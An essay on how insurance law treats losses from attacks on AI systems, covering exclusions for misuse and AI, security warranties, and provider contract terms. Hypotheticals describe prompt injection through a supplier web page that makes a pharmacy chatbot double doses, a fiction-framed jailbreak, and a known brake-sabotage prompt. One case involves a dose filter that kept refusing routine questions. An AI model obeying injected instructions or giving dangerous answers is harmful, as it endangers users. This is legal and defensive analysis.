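AI makes it easier for attackers to hide their identity or pose as someone else. Code written by a popular model reflects the model's style rather than the programmer's. An agent can work all night, so the hours of activity may not indicate the attacker's time zone. A model can also write a threatening message in fluent English or copy a rival group's published style. A prompt injection may leave even less to examine, perhaps a few sentences in an email from an account the attacker used once.

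Weak evidence generally helps the insured, since the insurer bears the burden of proof. But a criminal gang that imitates a state's hackers can still do the insured a lot of harm, particularly under a clause like Munich Re's, which lets the insurer rely on a reasonable inference that a state was involved when governments haven't said who was responsible. If that inference is wrong, the insurer could withhold payment for months before anyone discovers the imitation, and a small company might have closed by then.

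Missing evidence can also leave the insured unable to show that the policy was triggered, and attacks that destroy data, like the one on Stryker, often destroy traces of the attack too. If the insured loses its logs through its own fault, a court can penalise it for destroying relevant evidence, in some cases by letting a jury assume that the logs would have hurt its case. The insurer may also argue that the insured broke its duty to cooperate.

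## Testing the exclusions for misuse and intentional harm

Most attackers don't work for a government, and an insurer that cannot prove a state was involved may still refuse to pay because somebody misused the AI system. Weil and colleagues use "misuse" to mean a user instructing an AI system to cause harm or to do something unreasonably dangerous. Few policies simply exclude "misuse". Insurers instead rely on four kinds of clause, which differ mainly in whose intention counts.

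### Four kinds of clause

The standard American general liability form excludes injury or damage "expected or intended from the standpoint of the insured", so the test is what the insured itself expected or intended. A homeowner's policy that New York courts enforced had a stricter clause. It excluded injury that an insured person intended, and also injury that one could "reasonably" expect that person's crimes or deliberate acts to cause, even if that person did not expect it. Both clauses require the person who acted to be an insured, so the intentions of a stranger who jailbreaks a company's chatbot don't trigger either one.

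Insurers also exclude dishonest or criminal acts by the policyholder's own people. The standard American property form, for example, excludes loss from a "dishonest or criminal act" by the policyholder, its managers or its employees. Many technology errors and omissions policies have a similar clause that applies only after a final court ruling establishes the dishonesty, so the insurer pays for the legal defense until then. A stranger's jailbreak doesn't trigger this exclusion unless someone inside the company helped.

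A blameless company is more likely to lose coverage under an exclusion for harmful acts by anyone. One New York landlord's policy excluded any claim based on assault and battery, "whether or not committed by or at the direction of the insured". Another New York policy, quoted by the New York Appellate Digest, excluded claims arising out of any "assault, battery, fight, altercation, misconduct or other similar incident". Neither exclusion depends on the insured's state of mind.

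Conditions of use appear mainly in AI warranties and performance guarantees, which pay when a model performs worse than promised. Munich Re has sold such cover against model drift since 2018, according to Leung and colleagues. An insurer can price that promise only for an agreed use, such as reading invoices in English with the supplier's filters switched on. More generally, Trout (2025) explains in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insured companies have less reason to be careful, so insurers require certain practices and refuse claims from customers who break the terms. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI cover.

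As Leung and colleagues note, the signed wordings are generally not public, so it is hard to say how strict these conditions are. The most similar clause that a court has enforced may be the exclusion for overloaded cranes, where the insurer had to prove only the overload and nobody's intention mattered. Under an AI guarantee, much would depend on how the condition is worded. If the deployer promises to use the model only for invoices, a stranger's jailbreak doesn't break the promise. But if the guarantee applies only "while the model is used for invoices", the jailbreak may suspend the guarantee, even if the deployer did everything right.

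### The assault cases and weak safeguards

Assault and battery exclusions are the best-tested guide to whether insurance covers a company that failed to stop someone else's crime. In April 1991 someone assaulted Lynette Hunter in her New York apartment building, and she sued the owner for negligent security. The owner's insurer relied on the clause quoted above. A federal trial judge found the clause ambiguous and ruled for the owner, but the New York Court of Appeals disagreed in *Mount Vernon Fire Insurance v. Creative Housing Ltd* (1996). It held that Hunter's claim was based on assault if she would have had no claim "but for" the assault, and that it was "immaterial" whether the attacker was an employee or a stranger. The owner might be liable to Hunter for negligence, but the policy did not cover her claim.

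Four years later the same court ruled for the murdered tenant's landlord in *Agoado*. The rulings are consistent because *Agoado* settled only what "accident" means, while *Mount Vernon* decided what an exclusion removes from coverage after the insured has shown that an accident occurred.

Suppose a developer's liability policy excludes claims based on any person's criminal act. A man jailbreaks its model to plan a robbery, in which he injures a shop assistant, and she sues the developer for weak safeguards. She would have no claim but for the robbery, so under the New York test the developer has no cover, however reasonable its safeguards were. Some insurers explicitly exclude claims for failing to prevent the harm, which is what the shop assistant alleges. PropertyCasualty360 (2019) describes an exclusion for assault that included "a failure to prevent or suppress" one. The federal appeals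 court for Pennsylvania applied it to suits by victims of sex trafficking, according to Carlton Fields, an insurance law firm.

Some lawsuits against AI companies involve actual violence, so applying these exclusions to them would need no analogy. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Faces New Lawsuits Linked to Shooting at Canadian School* (2026) reports claims that OpenAI could have prevented a mass shooting. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports OpenAI's argument, in a separate case over a shooting at Florida State University, that it could not have known what the gunman planned. That may be a good defence to the lawsuit, but it would not help OpenAI against an exclusion like Mount Vernon's. OpenAI's insurance policies do not appear to be public, so it is unclear whether they contain one.

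The analogy is weaker for fraud and data theft, because an exclusion for assault does not apply to them and courts may refuse to extend it. In July 2026 the Pennsylvania Supreme Court considered a case in which insurers argued that they should not have to defend a Philadelphia hotel accused of enabling the trafficking of minors, because covering such conduct was against public policy. According to Insurance Journal's *Insurers Must Defend Hotels Accused of Sex Trafficking of Minors* (2026), the court replied that insurers could have written an exclusion and that it would not act as their "super-scrivener". An insurer that wants to exclude every crime committed with an AI system must therefore write that clause itself, at least in Pennsylvania.

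The insurer must also prove that there was a crime, which is hard if nobody can tell whether a chatbot's dangerous answer came from a hidden instruction or an ordinary mistake. Some claims do not depend on a crime. For example, a clinic that paid for a system advertised as resistant to manipulation could demand its money back if the clinic's own tests showed that it was not.

A developer could also cite two older New York cases in which fathers had let their sons use motor vehicles. The fathers' homeowner's policies excluded accidents involving vehicles, yet the courts held that the policies covered claims that the fathers had been careless in letting their sons use them. A developer that gives the public a powerful model is more like one of those fathers than a landlord with a broken lock. But the court in *Mount Vernon* limited the two cases to their facts, so the argument would probably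 work better outside New York.

Courts elsewhere have ruled both ways. A federal court in Georgia required an insurer to defend a hotel in a trafficking suit despite exclusions for abuse and intentional assault, according to Taft's *Insurer Must Defend Hotel from Allegations of Sex Trafficking*. An Indiana federal court ruled similarly in February 2026, according to Mondaq. But Mealey's *Assault Or Battery Exclusion Bars Coverage For Negligence Suit, 5th Circuit Says* (2026) reports that the Fifth Circuit ruled for the insurer in June 2026 in a case over a security guard's assault on a minor.

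Policyholders sometimes argue that such an exclusion makes the policy worthless. Carlton Fields' *Pennsylvania Federal Court Enforces Assault and Battery Exclusion and Sublimit* describes a bar that made this argument and lost. The bar's policy covered assaults up to $250,000, but earlier claims had used up that amount. The argument would be much stronger against a cyber policy that excluded everybody's crimes, because it would cover very little else. A bar policy that excludes fights still covers a customer who slips on a wet floor.

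### Four people and one chatbot

Suppose a pharmacy chain runs a chatbot that answers questions about medicines using stored dosage records. The chain has a general liability policy with the standard exclusion for harm the insured expected or intended. Another insurer guarantees the chatbot's accuracy. On four occasions, someone's interference leads to a dangerous overdose, and the injured person sues the chain.

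In the first case, an outside criminal hides instructions in a supplier's web page so that the chatbot doubles the recommended dose, then demands money to stop. The chain neither expected nor intended the overdose, and its staff did nothing dishonest, so the liability policy should pay. If the policy also excluded criminal acts by anyone, the chain would probably lose its cover even though it was a victim. The guarantee might not pay either way, since an insurer that measured accuracy on ordinary questions and genuine web pages could argue that it made no promise about sabotaged ones.

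In another overdose, a paying customer of the pharmacy tells the chatbot that he is writing a novel, gets it to state a dose it would normally withhold, takes that dose and ends up in hospital. His lawsuit would resemble the one described in Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*, in which a user blames missing safeguards for his suicide attempt, though nothing suggests that this user jailbroke the system. The pharmacy's customer intended to get round the safeguards, but he is not an insured, and he probably committed no crime. An insurer whose policy has the New York exclusion could instead argue that his act was "misconduct". The chain would reply that the word means violent misconduct because it appears next to "assault, battery, fight".

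The customer's behaviour may well defeat his lawsuit, but someone still has to pay for the defence. A liability insurer usually owes its insured a defence as well as any damages, provided the allegations might fall within the policy, even if they turn out to be groundless. For a claim like this, the defence could be worth more than the cover for damages.

In the third case, a branch manager switches off the chatbot's dose filter because it keeps refusing routine questions. He did this deliberately but did not mean to hurt anyone, so in most states the liability policy should pay. The dishonesty exclusion in the chain's other policies should not apply unless he lied about what he had done.

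California law is less favorable to policyholders. In *Ghukasian* (2022), a woman had hired contractors to cut down trees on land that she wrongly thought was hers. The court held that this was not an accident because she had meant them to cut the trees, and her mistake about who owned the land was irrelevant. The chain could argue that the overdose required a further event that the manager did not foresee, the chatbot's wrong answer, but that argument is weaker because the filter existed to stop wrong answers. The guarantee would be most at risk, because a condition that the filter stay on would be broken even if head office did not know it was off.

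The last person is an employee who alters the dosage records after the chain refuses him a promotion. He intended harm, and he may count as an insured, since liability policies usually cover employees for what they do at work. The standard general liability form applies "separately to each insured against whom claim is made", so the insurer can refuse to defend the employee and still have to defend the chain against a claim that it supervised him badly. California's highest court similarly held in *Ledesma* (2018) that an employee's sexual assault on a child could be an accident from the point of view of the employer accused of hiring him carelessly.

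The chain also has its own costs. The standard property form makes an exception to its dishonesty exclusion for "acts of destruction by your employees", but its provisions on electronic data remove that cover when an employee manipulates a computer system. A crime policy is unlikely to help, since the employee here stole nothing. The chain would do better with its cyber policy, because many cyber policies cover sabotage by a rogue employee unless he is one of the senior managers whose conduct the policy treats as the company's own.

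### Protecting the innocent co-insured

Whether one insured's crime removes another's cover can depend on a small difference in wording. Suppose two founders run an AI company and share a liability policy. One secretly builds a back door into the model and uses it to injure a customer, who sues them both. If the policy excludes harm intended by "the insured", the innocent founder can argue that she is still covered because she intended no harm. If it excludes harm intended by "an insured" or "any insured", many American courts would apply the exclusion to her too. The clause that treats each insured separately may not preserve her cover, since courts disagree about whether it or the exclusion prevails.

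The company's position is harder. It can distance itself from a junior employee, but the intentions of a founder who controls it are usually treated as its own. Errors and omissions policies often contain a clause that stops the insurer from attributing one person's dishonesty to another, with an exception for senior executives. This protection is useful, but it doesn't help against an exclusion for crimes committed by anyone, because that exclusion applies even if no insured did anything wrong.

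### When a known jailbreak becomes expected harm

If a developer discovers a jailbreak and chooses to keep selling the product, its insurer may argue that it expected the harm that followed. But if expecting harm meant knowing that someone would get hurt, no large developer could buy liability insurance. Suppose a model has 10 million users, and each has a one-in-a-million chance every year of jailbreaking it and injuring somebody. The developer should expect about ten injuries a year, and the chance of none is about one in 22,000. Carmakers also know that people will be hurt in crashes, and insurers still cover them.

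The knowledge must therefore be more specific. A California appeals court in an asbestos case distinguished general knowledge that a product might cause harm from awareness that harm was practically certain. Few developers would lose their cover under the second standard. In a trafficking case against the Red Roof hotel chain, the insurer wanted an Ohio federal court to infer that the chain had intended the harm, according to PropertyCasualty360 (2026). The court would do so only if the chain's act necessarily caused harm, and renting a room to a trafficker does not, unless he commits a further crime. Selling access to a model that somebody may jailbreak seems no more likely to meet that test.

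The strongest authority for insurers is the Delaware Superior Court's *Hartford Casualty Insurance Co. v. Instagram, LLC* (2026), which applied California law. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, wanted its general liability insurers to pay for its defence against several thousand lawsuits alleging that it had designed its platforms to addict children. The judge found that the lawsuits alleged only deliberate conduct, and that no "additional, unexpected, independent, and unforeseen happening" had caused the harm. Meta had chosen its designs on purpose, so it did not matter whether it had wanted to hurt anyone. Harmful posts by other users were not an unforeseen happening, since the platforms existed to deliver such content.

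The judge relied partly on two earlier cases involving misuse by others. In one, an insurer had no duty to defend an opioid distributor because the acts of doctors, pharmacists and drug users were "functionally inevitable" results of the distributor's methods. The other involved SureFire, a maker of gun accessories, and a mass shooting that the victims linked to its advertising. That ruling is under appeal.

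AI developers should expect their insurers to cite the Meta decision. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight American states sued OpenAI in October 2026 and that many of their claims resemble those against Meta. The decision would fit a claim that a chatbot's design caused harm even though it worked as intended. It fits a jailbreak less well, because the model is then doing what its developer tried to prevent. The judge accepted that a slip, such as a misprint in an advertisement or a dropped chainsaw, could be an accident, and an unnoticed flaw in a safeguard seems to be that kind of slip. But once the developer knows about the flaw, keeping the product on sale is a business decision.

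For example, a researcher tells a developer on 1 June that a certain prompt gets its model to explain how to sabotage the brakes of a popular van. On 20 June the prompt appears on a public forum. In July the police report that two people have used it and injured drivers. A quick fix would also block ordinary questions from mechanics, so the managers wait for the September release. In August another driver is hurt.

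Under the practical-certainty test, injuries to drivers before the police called should be covered, because the developer knew of a weakness but not that anyone was using it. The August claim is much harder to decide. Two injuries do not make a third certain, and the developer could point to anything it did in the meantime, such as blocking the best-known version of the prompt. An internal email predicting more injuries would hurt its case more than the police report. Coverage seems to end once managers believe that further injuries are nearly certain and continue anyway. Under the Delaware approach, the insurer might be able to refuse claims from an earlier date, perhaps the day the prompt became public, because the developer had acted deliberately and the misuse was foreseeable.

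That approach goes too far if courts apply it to every product decision. A driver who overtakes on a bend does so deliberately, but people buy liability insurance to cover such misjudgements. Malone and O'Neill, lawyers writing for policyholders in *Meta Coverage Ruling Could Erode Broad Duty To Defend* (2026), call the decision "potentially troubling". The judge noted a tension in California's cases, which treat the insured's subjective intent as irrelevant but still examine the insured's purpose.

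Meta asked the judge to reconsider, and later also cited a March 2026 verdict in which a California jury found it negligent. The judge refused in the Delaware Superior Court's *Order Denying Defendants Meta Platforms, Inc. and Instagram LLC's Motion for Reargument* (2026), explaining that the duty to defend depends on the allegations and on what the insurers knew when Meta reported the claims. He also entered a partial final judgment, which lets Meta appeal. His reasoning creates a dilemma for victims' lawyers, because the more they allege that a developer knew, the stronger their case against it but the weaker their chance of collecting from its insurer.

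When the developer learned of the jailbreak can matter as much as how much it knew. General liability policies typically exclude injuries that the insured knew about before the policy began. This would not affect the August driver, whose injury was new. Errors and omissions policies often go further and exclude claims from any mistake that the insured knew, before the policy began, might lead to a claim. If the developer renewed such a policy on 1 July, its insurer could argue that the new policy excludes claims from the jailbreak because the researcher reported it on 1 June, even though nobody at the company had heard of an injury when the policy was renewed.

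## Testing the AI exclusions and the security conditions

To refuse a claim, an insurer doesn't always have to prove who attacked an AI system or what the insured knew beforehand. If the policy excludes losses connected with AI, the insurer may only need to show that an AI system was involved. It may also be able to refuse if a security measure the insured described in its application was missing.

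### The exclusions written for AI

ISO, the part of Verisk that drafts standard forms for American insurers, has offered three optional endorsements on generative AI since January 2026. The operative part of ISO's *Exclusion* (2025), form CG 35 08, is a single sentence that takes away cover for bodily injury or property damage "arising out of" generative AI. The other two use the same phrase. Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, a guide from a trade association for insurance agents, lists what each one removes:

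- CG 40 47 removes general liability cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes libel and some invasions of privacy.
- CG 40 48 removes only the cover for personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 removes cover for bodily injury and property damage from policies on products and finished work.

All three exclusions define generative AI as a system trained on data with "the ability to create content or responses". The word "responses" could make the exclusions much broader. An insurer might argue that a model that sets a freezer's temperature meets the definition because it responds to sensor readings. The insured would point to the definition's examples (text, images, audio, video and code) and argue that ISO meant systems that produce that kind of content.

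These forms change only general liability policies, so they do not affect claims on crime or cyber policies. They matter when an attack on an AI system injures someone, damages property or leads to a published libel.

W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, wrote a much broader exclusion, form PC 51380, for three other kinds of liability policy: errors and omissions, directors' and officers' (claims against managers over how they ran the company) and fiduciary (claims over the management of staff benefit plans). It removes cover for claims "based upon, arising out of, or attributable to" the development, deployment or use of AI, whether "actual or alleged". According to Leung and colleagues, Berkley has filed a separate exclusion that extends to general liability.

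In April 2026 a lawyer at DAC Beachcroft showed London insurers a specimen "absolute exclusion" that closely follows Berkley's wording. *AI and Policy Wordings* (Hopkins, 2026) sets out the clause, which applies to AI used "by any person or entity", even if the insured has no AI of its own. It expressly extends to the insured's failure to detect messages that somebody else created with AI, any product or service that incorporates AI, and promises made by a chatbot. It applies only to claims that others bring against the insured, so it would not affect the insured's cover for its own losses.

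Other insurers have written their own AI exclusions. Policyholder Pulse's *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies* quotes one from Hamilton Insurance Group that covers only generative AI but excludes claims "in any way involving" its use.

### How many insurers use them

Nobody seems to know how many policies contain these exclusions. ISO's standard forms appear in more than 80 per cent of American property and casualty policies, but RAND has no data on how many insurers have adopted the AI endorsements, Hinton reports. Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the endorsements, didn't know either when Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) quoted him in July.

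State insurance commissioners had approved more than 80 per cent of requests by large insurers' subsidiaries to exclude AI-related damages, according to an April 2026 press report cited in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. Insurers don't have to use an approved exclusion, and AIG says it has no current plans to use the one it has.

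A co-founder of Testudo, which sells AI liability cover and so stands to gain from the ISO exclusions, predicted that 95 per cent of insurers would adopt them immediately. Alana McMullin, an insurance lawyer who also expects rapid adoption, told Insurance Journal that some insurers may hold back because a policy that excludes AI is harder to sell.

The law firm Fenwick says in *The End of ‘Silent AI’?* that cyber policies remain the most stable source of cover for AI-related risks. It warns, however, that insurers can also narrow cover by revising definitions or application questions, without adding an explicit AI exclusion. The broker Jeziorski (2026), in *Protecting Your Organization from AI Insurance Exclusions*, is more pessimistic and describes sweeping exclusions in cyber renewals too, but he names no insurer that has added one.

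### How broadly courts read "arising out of"

Courts often hold that a loss can arise out of something that was not its main cause. In *Mid-Century Insurance v. Lindsey* (1999), a boy climbing into a parked pickup truck through its rear window knocked a loaded shotgun on a rack, and the shot hit a man in the next car. The Texas Supreme Court held that the man's injury arose out of the use of the truck. That case concerned a promise of cover, which courts read broadly. But in *Utica National v. American Indemnity* (2004), which concerned an exclusion, the same court explained that "arising out of" requires only that the loss would not have happened without the thing named. New York's highest court applied much the same "but for" test to the words "based on" in a landlord's policy when it ruled against him in the Lynette Hunter case.

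New Jersey is more cautious. In *Flomerfelt v. Cardiello* (2010), a guest fell seriously ill after taking alcohol and drugs at a party. She sued the host, whose parents' policy excluded claims arising out of illegal drugs. The state's highest court required a substantial connection between the drugs and her injury. It ordered the insurer to defend the host because the harm might have come from the alcohol or from his delay in calling for help.

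No court appears to have decided how the phrase applies to AI. The broker Gallagher warns in *What construction companies should know* that the ISO exclusion may apply even when AI is only one contributing factor, and a Texas court might read it that way. Policyholder Pulse, a blog by lawyers for policyholders, argues that courts have refused to apply such wording to every remote connection, particularly where the injury could have happened without the excluded conduct.

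How much an AI exclusion covers depends heavily on how its wording is read. Leung and colleagues coded the ISO forms as excluding only three of their 55 AI threats because they counted only threats that the published wording directly captures, but they expect the forms to exclude more in practice. They coded Berkley's form as excluding 39 of the 55.

### Target, tool or bystander

The exclusions are easiest to apply when the AI system was the target. The pharmacy chain's chatbot, for example, doubled a dose after a criminal hid instructions in a supplier's web page. The chain's general liability policy should ordinarily cover the injured customer's claim. But if the policy includes CG 40 47, the insurer can refuse the claim on the broad reading, because the customer would not have taken that dose without the chatbot's answer.

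The exclusion probably still applies when a criminal has tampered with the chatbot, because an injury can arise out of both a crime and a chatbot, and the answer that hurt the customer was exactly the kind of content the exclusion describes. The chain would argue for a narrow reading, in which the injury arose out of the crime and the chatbot was merely what the criminal tampered with, as he might have tampered with the dispensary's scales.

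The chain has a stronger case for coverage if the customer also alleges that a pharmacist saw the dose, thought it odd and handed over the tablets anyway. That is an ordinary negligence claim, and an insurer must generally defend a whole lawsuit if any claim in it might be covered, according to Policyholder Pulse. A New Jersey court could treat the pharmacist's mistake as a separate cause, as one did with the host's delay. Under the "but for" test, the insurer could reply that without the chatbot there would have been no odd dose to notice.

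The Berkley form leaves much less room for coverage. If the wholesaler's hijacked agent places a ruinous order for another firm and that firm sues, the exclusion would apply on either reading, because the wholesaler sold a service that incorporates AI. CSIS notes that the words "actual or alleged" let an insurer refuse a claim even if the victim's lawyer is wrong about AI being involved.

The wholesaler can still argue that the exclusion makes the policy worthless. Courts have often refused to let an exclusion "swallow" the cover a policy promises, which could help technology companies in particular, according to Policyholder Pulse. The argument is good if the agent is all the wholesaler's technology business sells, but weak if the policy still covers ordinary software, just as the bar's policy still covered wet floors.

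The "but for" test can help the insured when the attacker uses AI as a tool. Suppose a thief gets a chatbot to write a letter in the style of an accountant's client, the accountant sends him $200,000 of the client's money, and the client sues. If the accountant's errors and omissions policy excludes only claims "arising out of" generative AI, she can argue that the thief could easily have written the letter himself, so the loss would have happened anyway. That would be harder to argue about a fake video call, which he could hardly have staged without AI. Under the specimen wording, the argument would fail in both cases, even if the accountant had never used AI, because the clause expressly includes failing to detect what a third party made with AI.

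An intruder with a stolen password copies patient records from a clinic, and the clinic's shareholders sue its directors for neglecting security. The clinic's AI assistant has access to the same files but played no part in the theft. The exclusion should not apply, even in Texas, where the court in the shotgun case added that an injury does not arise out of using a vehicle that was merely the place where it happened. If the intruder asked the assistant to find the most valuable records, the case becomes arguable, and the clinic will want logs showing that he could have found them with an ordinary search.

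Buyers can try to negotiate the wording. *"A-Eye" on Coverage*, by the law firm Jones Day, suggests deleting "arising out of" and adding exceptions for incidental use of AI and for security failures. The security exception would help the victim of an attack most, though the parties would still have to agree that a prompt injection is a security failure. Older policies may also help, since an overdose in 2025 usually falls under that year's general liability policy, which probably has no AI exclusion. Policyholder Pulse adds that if an insurer introduced the exclusion in 2026, this suggests that its earlier policies covered such claims.

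### Why insurers say they need them

Insurers have little loss history to price from. CSIS compares losses from confidently false AI output with other AI claims, and finds a range from 812 Canadian dollars, which Air Canada owed over its chatbot's advice, to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. The settlement concerned training data, so the two are very different kinds of event. Insurers also know little about how their customers use AI. In a mid-2025 survey of 144 people in the Lloyd's market, cited by CSIS, the Lloyd's Market Association found that most answers reflected "views and opinions rather than data". Lam told Insurance Journal that without exclusions underwriters might "walk away from the risk".

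Accumulation is the better reason. Hinton reports that RAND's list of ways AI losses could spread includes "universal attacks", which exploit the same weakness in many AI systems at once.

Abraham and Sharkey expect the problem to shrink as the market develops. They point out that cyber insurance also began with tiny amounts of cover and is now a $16.6 billion business in the United States. CSIS accepts that AI is hard to insure but objects that insurers are withdrawing cover when they could offer it in return for better safeguards.

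Accumulation justifies limiting the total an insurer pays for one event, but not refusing a claim by a single pharmacy customer. Like the strictest Lloyd's cyber clause, the ISO and Berkley forms have no threshold. The shortage of data makes it hard for insurers to set a price today, but an insurer that excludes every AI claim will never collect the data it needs.

### What the insured said on the application

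A company with no AI exclusion in its policy can still lose cover because of the security measures it described in its application. The best-known example is the lawsuit over Cottage Health, which runs hospitals in southern California.

Cottage bought a data-breach liability policy from Columbia Casualty, part of the CNA insurance group, that took effect on 1 October 2013. According to patients who later sued, the medical records of about 32,500 people were open to anyone on the internet from 8 October until December. Columbia said the server settings allowed anonymous access, which let the records appear in Google searches. Columbia paid $4.125 million to settle the lawsuit, plus more than $1 million for lawyers, investigators and other costs, but reserved the right to ask for the money back.

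Columbia Casualty's *Complaint for Declaratory Judgment, Rescission and Reimbursement of Defense and Settlement Payments* (2016) sought to rescind Cottage's insurance policy. In a questionnaire completed with its application, Cottage had said that it checked for security patches every week and installed them within 30 days, replaced factory settings, and could detect unauthorised access. Columbia alleged that some of the software was so old that patches no longer existed, that the factory settings had allowed anonymous access since the server was new, and that Cottage had no vulnerability scanner.

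Columbia relied on the questionnaire in three ways. The policy excluded losses involving any failure "to continuously implement the procedures and risk controls" in the application. It also made maintaining those controls a condition of cover. The policy was void if the application contained a misstatement that affected the insurer's decision to accept the risk, even if nobody meant to deceive. Rescission cancels the policy from its first day and returns the premium, so it defeats every claim under the policy, while an exclusion defeats only the claim it applies to.

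Neither side seems to have obtained a ruling on these clauses. A federal judge dismissed Columbia's first suit in July 2015 because the policy required the parties to try mediation or arbitration first. The decision did not address the exclusion, though Business Insurance (2015) called it a victory for policyholders. Mediation failed, and Columbia sued again in May 2016. The court paused that case in favor of one in a state court, and a year later Columbia was asking the Ninth Circuit to restart it, according to *Data Breach Coverage Case Wrongly Paused, 9th Circ. Told* (Sistrunk, 2017).

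Farella Braun + Martel's *New Case Highlights Deep Hole in Cyber Insurance Policies*, written by lawyers for policyholders, calls such a clause a "Mistake Exclusion". Insurance Thought Leadership's *The Devil Is in the Details of Cyber* objects that Columbia did not even accuse Cottage of recklessness. Both have a point, since companies buy this insurance largely because somebody will eventually forget a setting. But the policy still covered cases where an individual bypassed a control carelessly, or deliberately without the company's permission. Columbia alleged that the controls had never existed. If that was true, an insurer that based its price on Cottage's answers has a fair complaint.

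In the other leading dispute, the insured gave up within two months of being sued. International Control Services (ICS), an electronics manufacturer in Illinois, bought a $1 million cyber policy from Travelers in April 2022 and suffered a ransomware attack in May. Its president had signed a statement about multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. According to Reed Smith (2022), Travelers alleged that ICS claimed to use it for email, remote access and servers but used it only on its firewall. Insurance Journal (2022) reported that Travelers sued in July, saying it would not have issued the policy had it known.

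In August the two companies agreed that the policy was void from the start and covered no claims, past or future. The court entered the agreed order without a judge testing the evidence, so the case shows only how strong both sides thought the insurer's position was. The National Law Review describes the case as limited to its facts.

An insurer seeking to rescind a policy may not have to show that the false answer contributed to the loss. A company that wrongly said its staff used multifactor authentication could lose its cover for a prompt injection that no login check would have stopped. The rules vary by US state, and English law is more lenient. Under the Insurance Act 2015, if the insurer would have charged a higher premium had it known the truth, it can usually only reduce the payment in proportion, unless the false answer was deliberate or reckless.

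### Can anyone promise that a model resists jailbreaks?

Underwriters are starting to ask about AI. Beazley's underwriters ask structured questions about how a company governs it, according to CSIS. Hopkins suggests asking who checks the system's output and how qualified they are, what training its users get, whether clients have consented to the use of their confidential data, and what protects the system from cyber-attack. Most of Hopkins's questions concern ordinary mistakes, and only the last deals directly with attacks.

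Whether a model resists jailbreaks or prompt injection is also the most dangerous question to answer, because an honest company cannot say yes without qualification. Leung and colleagues put the accuracy of filters at about 95 per cent on known attack patterns, and call that a failing grade where security is critical. If a filter stops 95 attempts in 100 and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries twenty versions has a 64 per cent chance of getting at least one through. Attacks the filter's makers have never seen may succeed more often.

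A company can truthfully say that it filters incoming documents, tests the system every month and requires a person to approve payments above $5,000. It can also say what the system is unable to do. Leung and colleagues cite the programmer Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta", the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside world. An agent with all three is open to data theft through prompt injection, and the only certain defense is to remove one of them. An engineer can check a claim such as "Our agent reads customers' emails but cannot send anything outside the company".

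The company must then keep doing what it described. A clause like Cottage's requires a control to operate "continuously", which is difficult when another company supplies the model. If the developer replaces the model and the deployer's filter does not work with the new version, the deployer may have stopped implementing a control without knowing it. Cottage's policy made an exception for replacing a control with one at least as effective, and a deployer should ask for the same exception.

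The pharmacy chain could keep its cover under the exception for unauthorised acts, because its branch manager switched off the dose filter without head office's approval. The exception would not apply if head office had agreed to turn the filter off in busy weeks.

Employees can also undermine a company's insurance application by pasting client data into a public chatbot. Jeziorski says insurers treat such leaks as gross negligence or a failure to maintain stated security controls. That would be fair if the company had claimed to block such tools, but less fair if it had said only that it trained staff not to use them and one person ignored the training.

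### When reported flaws outrun fixes

Promises to fix software flaws quickly are becoming harder to keep. More than 100,000 vulnerabilities had been recorded in 2026 by mid-November, according to the technology site Clubic, or more than 300 a day. No company uses all the affected software, but a large one that promised to install every patch within 30 days, as Cottage did, has probably broken that promise at least once.

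A sensible clause would give the insured time to patch. Chubb, for example, has offered an endorsement on neglected software that gives the insured 45 days to patch a published flaw, after which the insured bears a growing share of any resulting loss. This is better than an exclusion that removes all cover after 30 days, because a company that has missed the deadline still has a reason to patch.

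Neither approach suits AI systems very well. EchoLeak, a prompt-injection flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, is in the public list of vulnerabilities, but Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, so customers could not have patched the flaw themselves. Many jailbreaks have no patch, only a better filter or further training that makes them less likely to work. A deployer could argue that a promise to install patches does not apply when nobody has issued one. The insurer might answer, as Columbia did, that the company chose to rely on something its maker had stopped fixing. That would be reasonable if the deployer had kept using a retired model, but not if it was using the current one.

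Developers are more exposed because they have to make the fix themselves. The developer in the earlier example learned on 1 June of a prompt for sabotaging a van's brakes and waited for its September release to fix it. Its insurer would have had to argue at length about whether the managers expected the August injury. If the developer had said on its application that it fixed reported safety flaws within 30 days, and its policy had a clause like Cottage's, the insurer would need to prove only when the developer learned of the flaw and when it fixed it.

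## Working out what developer, deployer and victim owe one another

When no insurer pays, the loss stays with whoever suffered it unless a contract or liability law moves it to someone else. The developer and the deployer nearly always have a contract with each other. The victim often has no contract with either, so she has to rely on negligence or product liability.

### The providers' standard terms

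Most deployers accept the developer's standard terms. In Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* and the general services agreement that OpenAI published in May 2025, each company promises to defend its customers against only one kind of outside claim, that the service infringes somebody's intellectual property. Neither promises to pay if an attacker uses the model to hurt someone.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
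|---|---|---|
| Outside claims the provider pays for | Intellectual property only | Intellectual property only |
| Outside claims the customer pays for | Those related to inputs from the customer or its users, or to their breaches of the usage policy | Those related to the customer's applications or content, or to use that breaches the agreement |
| Cap on other liability | Fees for the previous 12 months | Fees for the previous 12 months |
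| Exceptions to the cap | The promises to pay for outside claims | The same promises, gross negligence, willful misconduct and unpaid fees |
| Indirect losses, such as lost profits | Excluded | Excluded, unless the provider broke its security or confidentiality promises or was grossly negligent |

A new version of OpenAI's agreement took effect on 1 January 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks such terms. The new version still excluded indirect losses in August.

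A deployer that paid $60,000 in fees over the past year can therefore recover at most $60,000, even if a flaw in the model cost it millions. Anthropic's cap also applies to claims for negligence and defective products. OpenAI's exception for broken security promises lets the customer claim lost profits but leaves the cap in place.

The promises to pay for outside claims have no cap, and for attacks only the pharmacy chain makes one. If a customer injured in an attack sues both the chain and the developer, the chain may have to pay the developer's legal fees and any damages the developer owes. The chain's insurer may not cover this, since many liability policies exclude liability the insured took on by contract.

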